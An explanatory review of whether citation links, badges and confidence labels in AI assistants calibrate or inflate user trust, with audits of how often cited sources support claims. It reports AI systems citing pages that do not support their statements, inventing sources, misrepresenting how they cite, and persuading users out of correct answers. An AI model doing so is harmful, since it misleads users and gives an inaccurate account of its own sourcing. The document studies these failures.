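# Do verified-claim badges and citation links in AI answers calibrate trust or inflate it?

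## What citation links, badges and confidence labels tell the reader

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in prose, and Google's search pages now show similar machine-written summaries called AI Overviews. Language models sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones, so companies add numbered links, website icons, coloured highlights and phrases about how sure the system is. These are supposed to help readers tell reliable statements from unreliable ones, but they may instead make everything on the screen look more reliable. A display calibrates trust if it raises belief in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones, and inflates trust if it raises belief in both.

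### How an answer gets its links

A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training, without consulting any documents. To produce sourced answers, companies add a search step. Google calls this retrieval-augmented generation in its guide for website owners. The system fetches pages from the search index, uses them to generate a response, and shows links to pages that "support the information in the response". One question can trigger several searches. In Google's example, the model might answer a question about a lawn full of weeds by searching separately for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. ChatGPT works similarly. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might rewrite the question as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results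 and then send a narrower query.

A model can mark its citations as it writes. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes how this works. The developer gives each piece of source material an identifier, such as "block1". The model receives both and, after a sentence that needs a source, writes the matching identifier between special markers. Ordinary software then finds the markers, looks up the identifier and replaces them with a link. A link can point to a whole document, to a block such as one paragraph of a contract, or to a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for the model to cite, and a link to an entire employee handbook is little help to someone checking a claim.

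OpenAI's suggested instructions for the model include never inventing an identifier and citing only sources that directly support the text. A program can enforce the first rule because an invented identifier won't match anything in the lookup. But a lookup can't determine whether a cited source supports a sentence, because that depends on what each of them means.

Other systems add links after the text is written. Anthropic built Claude's research tool from a lead agent and several subordinate agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* describes a separate "CitationAgent" that goes through the documents and the report to find where in the sources the citations should point. Google's search summaries seem to fall somewhere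 in between. An earlier version of Google's guide *AI features and your website* says that models find additional supporting pages "while responses are being generated".

A link added after the model has written a statement can lead to a page the model never used. A citation is called faithful only if the model drew the statement from the cited source. An unfaithful citation may still lead to a page that supports the claim, and it looks the same to the reader as a faithful one. Readers can't reliably find out which kind they have by asking the assistant. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

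### Three families of display

A **citation link** is a number, icon or link that attaches a source to an AI answer or to one statement in it. ChatGPT places citations in the text. On desktop, users can hover over a citation to preview the source or click it to open the page. Some answers also have a Sources button, which lists the cited pages mixed with other relevant links. Gemini's Sources button opens a panel to the right of the answer.

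These arrangements change often. Links in Google's AI answers used to cluster at the end or in source panels, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews*. Google vice president Budaraju then announced, in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026), more links beside the relevant text and hover previews that show the site's name or the page's title. That August, OpenAI appeared to make sources harder to reach. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported that the Sources button had, for some answers, moved into a three-dot menu, which adds a click.

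A **verified-claim badge** is a mark meaning that someone or something has checked a claim against evidence, such as a tick, a green highlight or a line reading "5/5 claims verified". An early example was Gemini's "Double-check response" button. When a user pressed it after reading an answer, Google Search looked for web content resembling the answer's statements. According to Google's help page, green meant that the search had found content "likely similar" to the statement, and orange meant that it had found content likely to differ, or nothing relevant. Statements with no highlight were ones that the system lacked the information to evaluate, or that were not meant as fact. Orange therefore covered both statements that other pages contradict and statements that no other page discusses, which a careful reader would want to tell apart.

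Google has probably removed the double-check button from Gemini. Google (2024) was still directing business customers to a help page on double-checking in September 2024, and an older index of Google's help centre lists a page on how to "view related sources & double-check responses". The current page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer mentions double-checking in its title or text. Google doesn't seem to have announced the change. Its *Release Notes* (2026) contain no entry about a removal between September 2025 and July 2026, but that is weak evidence because the notes mostly list additions.

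Several badge-like labels now in Google's products describe the source, and none involves checking the sentence next to it. "Subscribed" marks a link to a news outlet that the user pays for. "Preferred", announced for AI answers in Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, marks a site that the user has picked. "Highly Cited" marks original reporting that other outlets often refer to (Android Central, *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*). Google also uses the word "verified" loosely. Its *Gemini Drop February 2026* (2026) advertises "verified scientific citations", but the feature is direct links to scientific papers.

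A **confidence indicator** is a label, percentage, colour or phrase showing how sure the system is of its answer, such as "85% confident" or "this is probably right". It doesn't need a source. In practice, confidence indicators can be hard to distinguish from badges. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a library of interface-design examples, treats the green and orange highlights as a visual expression of uncertainty. But the colours depended on whether a search found similar text, not on how likely the statement was to be right, so a common mistake could be highlighted green and an obscure truth orange.

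General cautions do not belong in this family either, because a notice with the same wording under good and bad answers does not help the reader tell them apart. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reported one example, a larger notice that Google tested under AI Overviews in November 2025 with the words "Double-check important information". Labels such as "Made with AI" fall outside the subject because they concern who or what wrote a text, not what supports it.

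### Four things a link can mean

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the public pool closes on Sundays, and it answers "The pool closes at 8 p.m. on Sundays", followed by a link. The reader might take that link to mean that the source exists, that it is on the topic, that it supports the claim, or that the claim is true.

Suppose an AI answer says that a pool closes at 8 p.m. on Sundays and links to a source. The model may have made up the web address, in which case the link leads to an error message. If a page opens, the source exists, but it may be the timetable of another pool. If it is the right pool's page, it is on topic, but it may list only weekday hours. A source supports a claim when someone who reads it would find the claim stated there or following from it, so a page that lists an 8 p.m. Sunday closing time supports the answer. The answer can still be wrong if the timetable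 dates from last summer and the pool now closes at 6 p.m.

A cited page can support a claim only if it deals with the claim's subject, and it can do that only if it exists. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on any of these conditions. For example, the pool may close at eight even though the link is dead. A bad citation removes one reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

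Each proposition also takes more work to check than the one before. The reader can confirm that the source exists by clicking the link, and that it covers the topic by glancing at the page. To check that the source supports the answer, the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare the two, which may take several minutes in a long report. Checking that the claim is true can require going beyond the source, for example by telephoning the pool.

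Companies differ in how much they promise about their citations, and Google's own descriptions are inconsistent. In its guide for website owners, Google says its search links lead to pages that support the response. On the Gemini help page, it promises only content "related to parts of Gemini's response", which could cover a page on the same topic that doesn't support the answer. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source, check that it supports the answer and look at its date. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the two most laborious checks to the reader. Researchers have measured how often real citations fail to support their claims.

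With a badge, the reader also needs to know who did the checking and against what. If a program compared the sentence about the pool with the linked page, a green tick means that the page supports the sentence, and the old timetable would pass. If a program searched the web for similar statements, as Gemini's did, the tick means that other pages agree, and three directory sites that copied the old timetable would be enough to produce a tick. The tick bears directly on whether the answer is true today only if somebody rang the pool. With a score such as "5/5 claims verified", the reader also needs to know how the program decided that the answer contained five claims and not eight.

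Google's search results used to show articles by human fact-checkers differently from ordinary results, using a tagging system called ClaimReview. Google ended that display in June 2025, according to *The web just got a little harder to trust*, an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

### References in nine systems

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) provide the most detailed inventory of citation displays in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*. In the first week of July 2025, they put 30 questions about sports, politics, geography, science and literature to each of nine systems: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen. The 270 answers contained 1,517 references, or between five and six per answer on average.

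All nine systems put references inside the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header. Eight showed a clickable address, seven an icon, seven some descriptive text and five a number. Every system let the user click a reference, seven showed a preview on hovering, and three let the user highlight passages to cite or quote them. A person who switches assistants therefore has to learn again where the sources are and what the marks mean.

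The quantity varied more than the layout. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, ChatGPT 9.5 on average, Hunyuan 4.0 and DeepSeek 2.1. To see how stable these counts were, Ouyang and Narechania asked every question five more times in fresh sessions and computed Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T)

Here k is the number of runs, S is the sum of the variances of the counts within each run, and T is the variance of the counts after adding them across runs. If the same questions draw many references every time, T is much larger than S and α is close to 1. ChatGPT scored 0.961, Hunyuan 0.960 and DeepSeek 0.811, all above the 0.70 minimum that researchers usually accept.

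Claude's reported score of 1.000 is odd, because when the count never varies, S and T are both zero and the formula is undefined. Ouyang and Narechania suspect a fixed limit in the software. If they are right, ten links under an answer reflect a setting and don't show how much evidence there was. The measure also covers only the number of references, so two runs with ten links each would count as perfectly consistent even if they had no source in common.

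Ouyang and Narechania rated source quality with the CRAAP test, a checklist that scores a source from 1 to 4 on each of currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan scored lowest, at 11.65. One author rated the sources and settled the final scores with the other, so small differences in score are weak evidence of a difference in quality.

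On the individual criteria, Qwen's references had the second-highest rating for authority (3.22) but the lowest for relevance (2.03), while Mistral's were among the most relevant (3.48) but had the lowest authority (2.36). A respectable publisher's name beside an answer is therefore poor evidence that the cited page deals with the question. References that did not exist or could not be opened received the minimum score for accuracy and relevance. None of the five criteria measures whether a source supports the sentence it is attached to, so a system could score well on this test and still cite sources that don't support its claims.

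In their conclusion, the two researchers write that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations", when readers need interactive elements that help them verify answers. They had also watched 12 undergraduates use all nine systems. The students had to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, with no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system, and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale, even for systems whose references had scored poorly. Twelve students are too few to estimate a rate for the general public, but these students mostly judged accuracy without looking at the sources, even though evaluating accuracy was their task. The word "static" is a little unfair to the designers and better describes how the students used the references,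 since every system had clickable references and most had previews.

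## What it means for trust to be calibrated or inflated

Satisfaction scores can't establish that Ouyang and Narechania's 12 students trusted the answers too much, though their satisfaction looks like misplaced trust. To tell, we would need to know how often the answers were right and which ones the students believed.

### Trust, reliance and discernment

Trust is what a person reports believing about an answer or a system. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people who work with machines such as autopilots, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does, such as adopting the answer or keeping their own. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

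Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation.

Calibration is how closely trust matches how often the answers are right. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a reader who gives its answers an 80% chance of being right is calibrated on average. But that reader might be giving 80% to every answer, including the wrong ones. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's better and worse performance. Fully calibrated trust matches the success rate on average and is higher for the answers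 that are more likely to be right.

Discernment is a simple measure of that second requirement. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, compute it by subtraction:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

A reader who gives true claims 70% trust and false claims 40% has a discernment of 30 points, the difference between the two, while a reader who gives every claim 80% has a discernment of zero.

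A rise in average trust doesn't show whether a display calibrates trust or inflates it. Suppose a company adds links to its assistant's answers, 80% of which are right, and average trust goes up by ten points. The rise is a correction for readers who started at 70% and inflation for those who started at 80%. Even the correction may be worthless. A reader might start with 75% trust in right answers and 50% in wrong ones, which averages 70%. If the links raise trust in the wrong answers to 100% and leave trust in the right ones unchanged, the average becomes 80%. That matches the assistant's accuracy, even though the reader now trusts wrong answers more than right ones.

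### The two reliance rates

To measure reliance case by case, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their own. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. In four of them the person and the AI agreed from the start, so an observer can't tell whose judgement the person relied on. Schemmer and colleagues set those four aside and compute two rates from the rest:

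relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose someone answers 100 questions with an assistant's help. On 40 of them, the person starts out wrong and the assistant is right. The person switches to the assistant's answer on 30 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 75%. On another ten, the person starts out right and the assistant is wrong. The person keeps their own answer on four of those, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. Higher is better for both rates. Someone who always follows the assistant has 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A display that only makes people more likely to follow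 the assistant will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

The four discarded outcomes matter for citations, though. If a swimmer wrongly believes that the pool closes at eight and the assistant repeats the mistake with a link attached, the link may make the swimmer more confident in the error, and neither rate will count it. An older scoring method does count this as overreliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, of which ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer's. Both rates also require people to give an answer before they see the assistant's, and people often consult an assistant because they don't have one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that asking for a first answer may anchor people to it, which would make them look more independent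 than they are in ordinary use.

### How far a badge should move belief

Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. A verified-claim badge appears on 90% of the true claims and, because the checking is imperfect, on 60% of the false ones, so 72 true claims and 12 false ones have a badge. A reader who sees the badge should therefore be about 86% confident (72/84) that the claim is true. Of the 16 claims without a badge, eight are true and eight are false, so confidence in those should fall to 50%.

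Now suppose a stricter checker badges only 10% of the false claims. Two false claims then carry the badge alongside 72 true ones, so the badge justifies about 97% confidence (72/74) that a claim is true.

Before any badge appears, the odds that a claim is true are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.

odds after seeing the badge = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of true claims that get the badge ÷ share of false claims that get it

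The loose badge has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds that a claim is true from 4:1 to 6:1, or a probability of 86%. The strict badge has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds to 36:1. For a claim without a badge, the ratio is calculated from the shares of true and false claims that don't get one. With the loose badge, that ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the odds fall to 1:1.

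| The badge lands on | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief with badge | Justified belief without badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true claims, 60% of false | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 90% of true claims, 10% of false | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| 90% of true claims, 90% of false | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The badge in the last row provides no evidence that a claim is true, however thorough it looks. Neither does a citation link that appears after every sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

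If a reader sees the loose badge and raises their belief to 97%, their trust is inflated by 11 points. They were right to raise their belief, but they treated a loose check as a strict one. This mistake is hard to avoid because both badges could be the same green tick, and only someone who knows how often the tick appears on false claims can work out how much it should raise their belief. The justified level of belief also depends on the topic. On a subject where the assistant is right only half the time, the loose badge raises the odds from even to 1.5 to 1, which justifies 60% belief.

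If readers were calibrated before a badge was introduced, it should also leave their average belief unchanged. With the loose badge, 84 claims at 86% and 16 claims at 50% average 80%, which is where the reader began. Readers should trust unbadged claims less to offset their increased trust in badged ones, but they may not do so. So when average belief goes up after a company introduces badges, either people trusted the answers too little before or they trust them too much now.

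Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this kind of reasoning into a benchmark: the best score that a perfectly rational person could get from the same information. They use it to attack the usual definition of overreliance. Consider a reader who believes badged claims at exactly 86% and adopts all 84 of them. Twelve turn out to be false, so the usual definition records 12 cases of overreliance, although the reader made no error of reasoning. Guo and colleagues say instead that people over-rely when, in cases of disagreement, they follow the AI more often than the rational person would. They then split the lost score in two:

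reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

R is the score a rational person would get, and B is the score people actually got. Rm is the score those people would have gotten if they had followed the AI just as often but chosen the occasions perfectly. Δ is how much higher R is than the score from always siding with the AI or always siding with the human, whichever is better. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

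*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why the objection is serious. Students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. In a fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the answer that the student had been most confidently right about, and 67% of students changed their minds. When the assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, it persuaded only 21%. Four right answers in a row are a reason to listen to the fifth, so many of the 67% were arguably responding sensibly to the evidence, even though they ended up with a wrong answer. Counting the wrong answers people adopt is the right way to measure harm, but the badge arithmetic is a better guide to whether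 the reader made a mistake.

The result of that experiment depended on feedback. Other students had the same conversations but never learned the right answers. The assistant that had always been right talked 38% of them out of a correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong talked 48% out of it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who never find out which badged claims were false are in a similar position, and it is hard to see how they would learn how reliable the badge is.

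### Displays that are hard to classify

Suppose links raise belief in true claims from 70% to 80% and belief in false claims from 40% to 50%. Discernment, the gap between the two, stays at 30 points. If 80 of every 100 claims are true, average belief rises from 64% to 74%, which is closer to the correct 80%. If belief had started at 90% and 60%, the same ten-point rises would take the average from 84% to 94%, further above 80%. So a display that raises belief in both true and false claims does not always inflate trust. When readers start out too suspicious, it can bring their average belief closer to the share of claims that are true, but it does not help them decide which claims to doubt.

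Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, separate these two effects with a method from the psychology of perception. One quantity, d′, measures how well people tell true from false. The other, c, measures how much it takes for them to accept anything at all. If H is the share of true claims that people accept and F the share of false ones, then

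d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 0.84. If a display moves them to 90% and 67%, d′ is still 0.84, and only the threshold c has dropped, from −0.42 to −0.86. Simple subtraction gives a different verdict, because the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 23. Researchers who choose between the two measures after seeing the data can get the conclusion they prefer.

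A display that lowers belief in true and false claims alike looks like a success in any experiment that tests only false claims. Guay and colleagues object to such experiments for this reason and because true claims are usually more common. If a warning makes people reject an extra ten in every hundred claims of each kind, then among 80 true and 20 false claims they lose eight truths and avoid two falsehoods. The warning helps overall only if believing a falsehood does more than four times as much harm as missing a truth, which may hold for drug doses but probably doesn't for swimming pool timetables. Guay and colleagues want researchers to state how they weigh the two errors before running the experiment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a score that penalises accepting a wrong answer more than rejecting a right one.

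This happens with real interventions. Gawronski and colleagues point to a reanalysis of games designed to "inoculate" players against misinformation. Players accepted fewer false items because they had become more skeptical of everything, but they were no better at telling true from false. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of AI advisers, reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. Making the advice harder to use could change how much people relied on it overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

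Average accuracy can also rise while people get worse at resisting errors. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. People who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones follow it half the time, adopting 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and end up with 50% accuracy. With one display, they follow the AI only 30 times, always when it is right, and accuracy rises to 60%. With another, they follow it 90 times, adopting 60 right answers and all 30 wrong ones, and accuracy again rises to 60%. An experimenter who reports only accuracy will call the two displays equally good. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the second pattern among dermatologists. Their accuracy rose, but they resisted wrong answers less when a citation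 seemed to support them.

The second display may still be worth having, since ten more answers in every hundred are right. But it has inflated trust in the wrong answers, and this gets harder to spot as the AI improves. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people who accept every answer will also be right 95% of the time, but they will catch none of its errors.

Some displays seem to calibrate trust. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to rate a chatbot's correct statements about data as more accurate, and its incorrect ones as less accurate, when citations led to the analysis behind them. However, the two findings come from separate experiments.

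### What ratings, choices and logs can show

Questionnaires are the most direct way to learn what people believe, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much research for still measuring trust with one overall rating, which can't show whether trust rises and falls with reliability. Such a rating also can't be directly compared with accuracy, so nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in an assistant that is right 80% of the time. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring users' trust as they work, gives an example of this problem. The system classed every session as "under-trust" before the user and the AI had exchanged a word, because its measures of the two did not match.

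Trust ratings can also mix a judgement of accuracy with a judgement of what is at stake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, one of whom reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be right. The assistant was equally accurate in both situations. Asking people for the probability that each claim is true avoids much of this problem, because researchers can compare their answers directly with how often such claims are true.

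People's choices when money is at stake show what they will act on. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's advice, and paid them a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct decision. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Rated trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. However, the rise in AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and needs to be replicated.

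Jones and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. In one of their experiments without feedback, students said that the always-right assistant had been wrong less often than the always-wrong one. Yet in the final conversation the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89% of the students who disagreed with them. The students expressed a suspicion in the questionnaire that they didn't act on, so neither measure can replace the other. It is also impossible to tell from choices alone why someone switched. The stakes are often artificial too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise.

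Logs record people pursuing their own purposes, which no laboratory can quite reproduce. But as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, a conversation record shows what the user said next and mostly doesn't show their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who never opens a link may trust the answer, not care, or already know it. Logs also seldom include whether the answer was right. Without that information, a count of how often users go along with the AI has the same flaw as average trust, because it adds good decisions to bad ones. Experiments can have this flaw too. Eight of those in Raees and Papangelis's review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used such counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

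Some researchers collect several measures at once. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) records whether people flag errors in an AI's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict, and how much they say they trust it. For citation links and badges, the most informative experiment would use claims whose truth the researchers know and assign the display at random. Participants would estimate the probability that each claim is true and make a choice about it that they are paid to get right. These conditions would be quite unlike ordinary use, where readers aren't paid for accuracy and most are in a hurry.

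## How often cited sources fail to support the claim

A citation link should raise a reader's belief in a claim more if cited pages usually support the claims they are attached to. Researchers have measured how often they do since 2023. For systems running in 2025 and 2026, they found support for anywhere from fewer than 40% to more than 90% of citations. Much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers defined a claim, a source and support.

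### Citation precision and citation recall

Suppose an assistant's answer contains five statements and six citations. A reader opens every cited page and finds that three statements have full support from their citations, and that four citations support the statement they are attached to.

citation recall = statements with full support from their citations ÷ statements that need a source = 3/5 = 60%

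citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations = 4/6 ≈ 67%

Recall measures how much of the answer a reader could confirm by opening every link, and precision measures how likely any one link is to support its sentence. If an assistant wrote five sentences and added a single, supporting link to one of them, it would have perfect precision but 20% recall. If it attached hundreds of pages to every sentence, it might reach perfect recall, but most of the links would be useless.

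In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied both measures to AI search engines. They counted every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious. They excluded only statements about the assistant itself and questions to the user.

They also needed a rule for partial support. In their example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a link after each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, so both citations count towards precision. If the second page never mentioned cholesterol, neither citation would count, even though the first page supports half of the sentence.

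Whether partial support counts can affect measured citation precision more than anything the assistant does. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three AI models worked as research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Of the 4,649 citations that led to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. Precision is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too.

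### Who decides whether a page supports a claim

Liu and colleagues employed 34 people to read the pages. The raters asked whether an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence if it began "According to the cited webpages". This is slow, so most later researchers have used software. Some use an entailment classifier, which is a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Others use an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model given the claim, the page and a set of rules for judging whether the page supports the claim.

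Software and people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested HallOumi, a classifier from the AI company Oumi, on 100 statements from Google's AI Overviews. Human coders found support for 67 of the statements, and HallOumi found support for 54. They disagreed on 19 statements, and in 16 of those the humans found support and HallOumi did not.

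Those figures make it possible to correct for the classifier's strictness. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and wrongly passed three of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi passes should be

0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s)

HallOumi passed 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. Solving for s gives (0.471 − 0.091)/(0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%, the corrected rate that Agnoli and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

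LLM judges can also disagree. When Claude Opus replaced a GLM model as the judge in *OpenBioRQ*, the share of citations judged to lead to the wrong paper fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. Detailed rules seem to help. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) gave their judge, a version of Grok, five labels with worked examples. A claim could be "clear" (the source states it), "vague" (the source implies it or states something broader), "ambiguous" (two sources conflict), "incorrect" (a source contradicts it) or "omitted" (no source mentions it). Two people labelled 100 of the same claims and settled their few differences, and the judge agreed with their final labels on 98.

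### Answers from AI search

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have lower precision, with a correlation of −0.96. Four engines are very few for a correlation, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for it. Some engines copied closely from their sources, which made their sentences easy to support but often irrelevant to the question. These figures are out of date, since all four products have closed or changed their underlying model.

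Wu and colleagues followed in 2025 with SourceCheckup, an automated check of the sources that language models give for medical answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times.

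Three groups audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026, providing the most recent measurements of a product in everyday use. Oumi ran one audit at the request of the New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews that ran on Gemini 3 contained the right answer. But the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims, and only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

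Oumi had run the same test a few months earlier, when the overviews still used Gemini 2. Accuracy rose with the new model, but readers were apparently less able to confirm the correct answers from the linked pages. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

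The Decoder reported that Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points on a corrected version that Google built. That is a fair answer on accuracy, but it doesn't address whether cited sources would support claims more often in ordinary searches. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its judge. It compared claims only with the passage that each link pointed to, so a claim stated elsewhere on the same page would have failed.

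Xu and colleagues found a much higher rate of support. They collected 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview, and split the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims. The sources supported 89.0% of the claims, counting both "clear" and "vague" support. The most common failure, at 7.0% of all claims, was "omitted", meaning that the cited pages did not mention the claim. For example, one overview said that Coachella tickets were available on the site AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. Another 2.7% of claims contradicted a source. For example, one overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but the cited pages said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

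In the most recent of the three audits, Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. After their correction, the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a readable citation. In one overview, Google advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The 56.7% figure excludes them, but Liu and colleagues' definition of recall treats them as failures. Adding them to the 12,175 scored statements lowers the share with support to about 40%. Google cited no sources in 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions, where readers would most want them, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. This was partly because many of the high-risk questions were long, and the pattern weakened among shorter questions.

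### Research agents and legal reports

Research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations throughout. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent around each of 14 language models and gave the agents 130 research questions. For every citation, the researchers tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

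For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of each model's links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, yet only 48% of its citations passed. A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would conclude that the report is well sourced. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the rankings are out of date.

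More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues let models use their tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

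Onweller and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the problem. If several sentences came before a single link, the software treated the link as a source for all of them, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Du and colleagues reached much higher figures with DeepResearch Bench, from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives Du and colleagues' range as 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. OpenAI's newer models seem unlikely to cite so much worse than its older product, so Onweller and colleagues were probably stricter. On DRACO, a third test with 100 tasks based on what people ask Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

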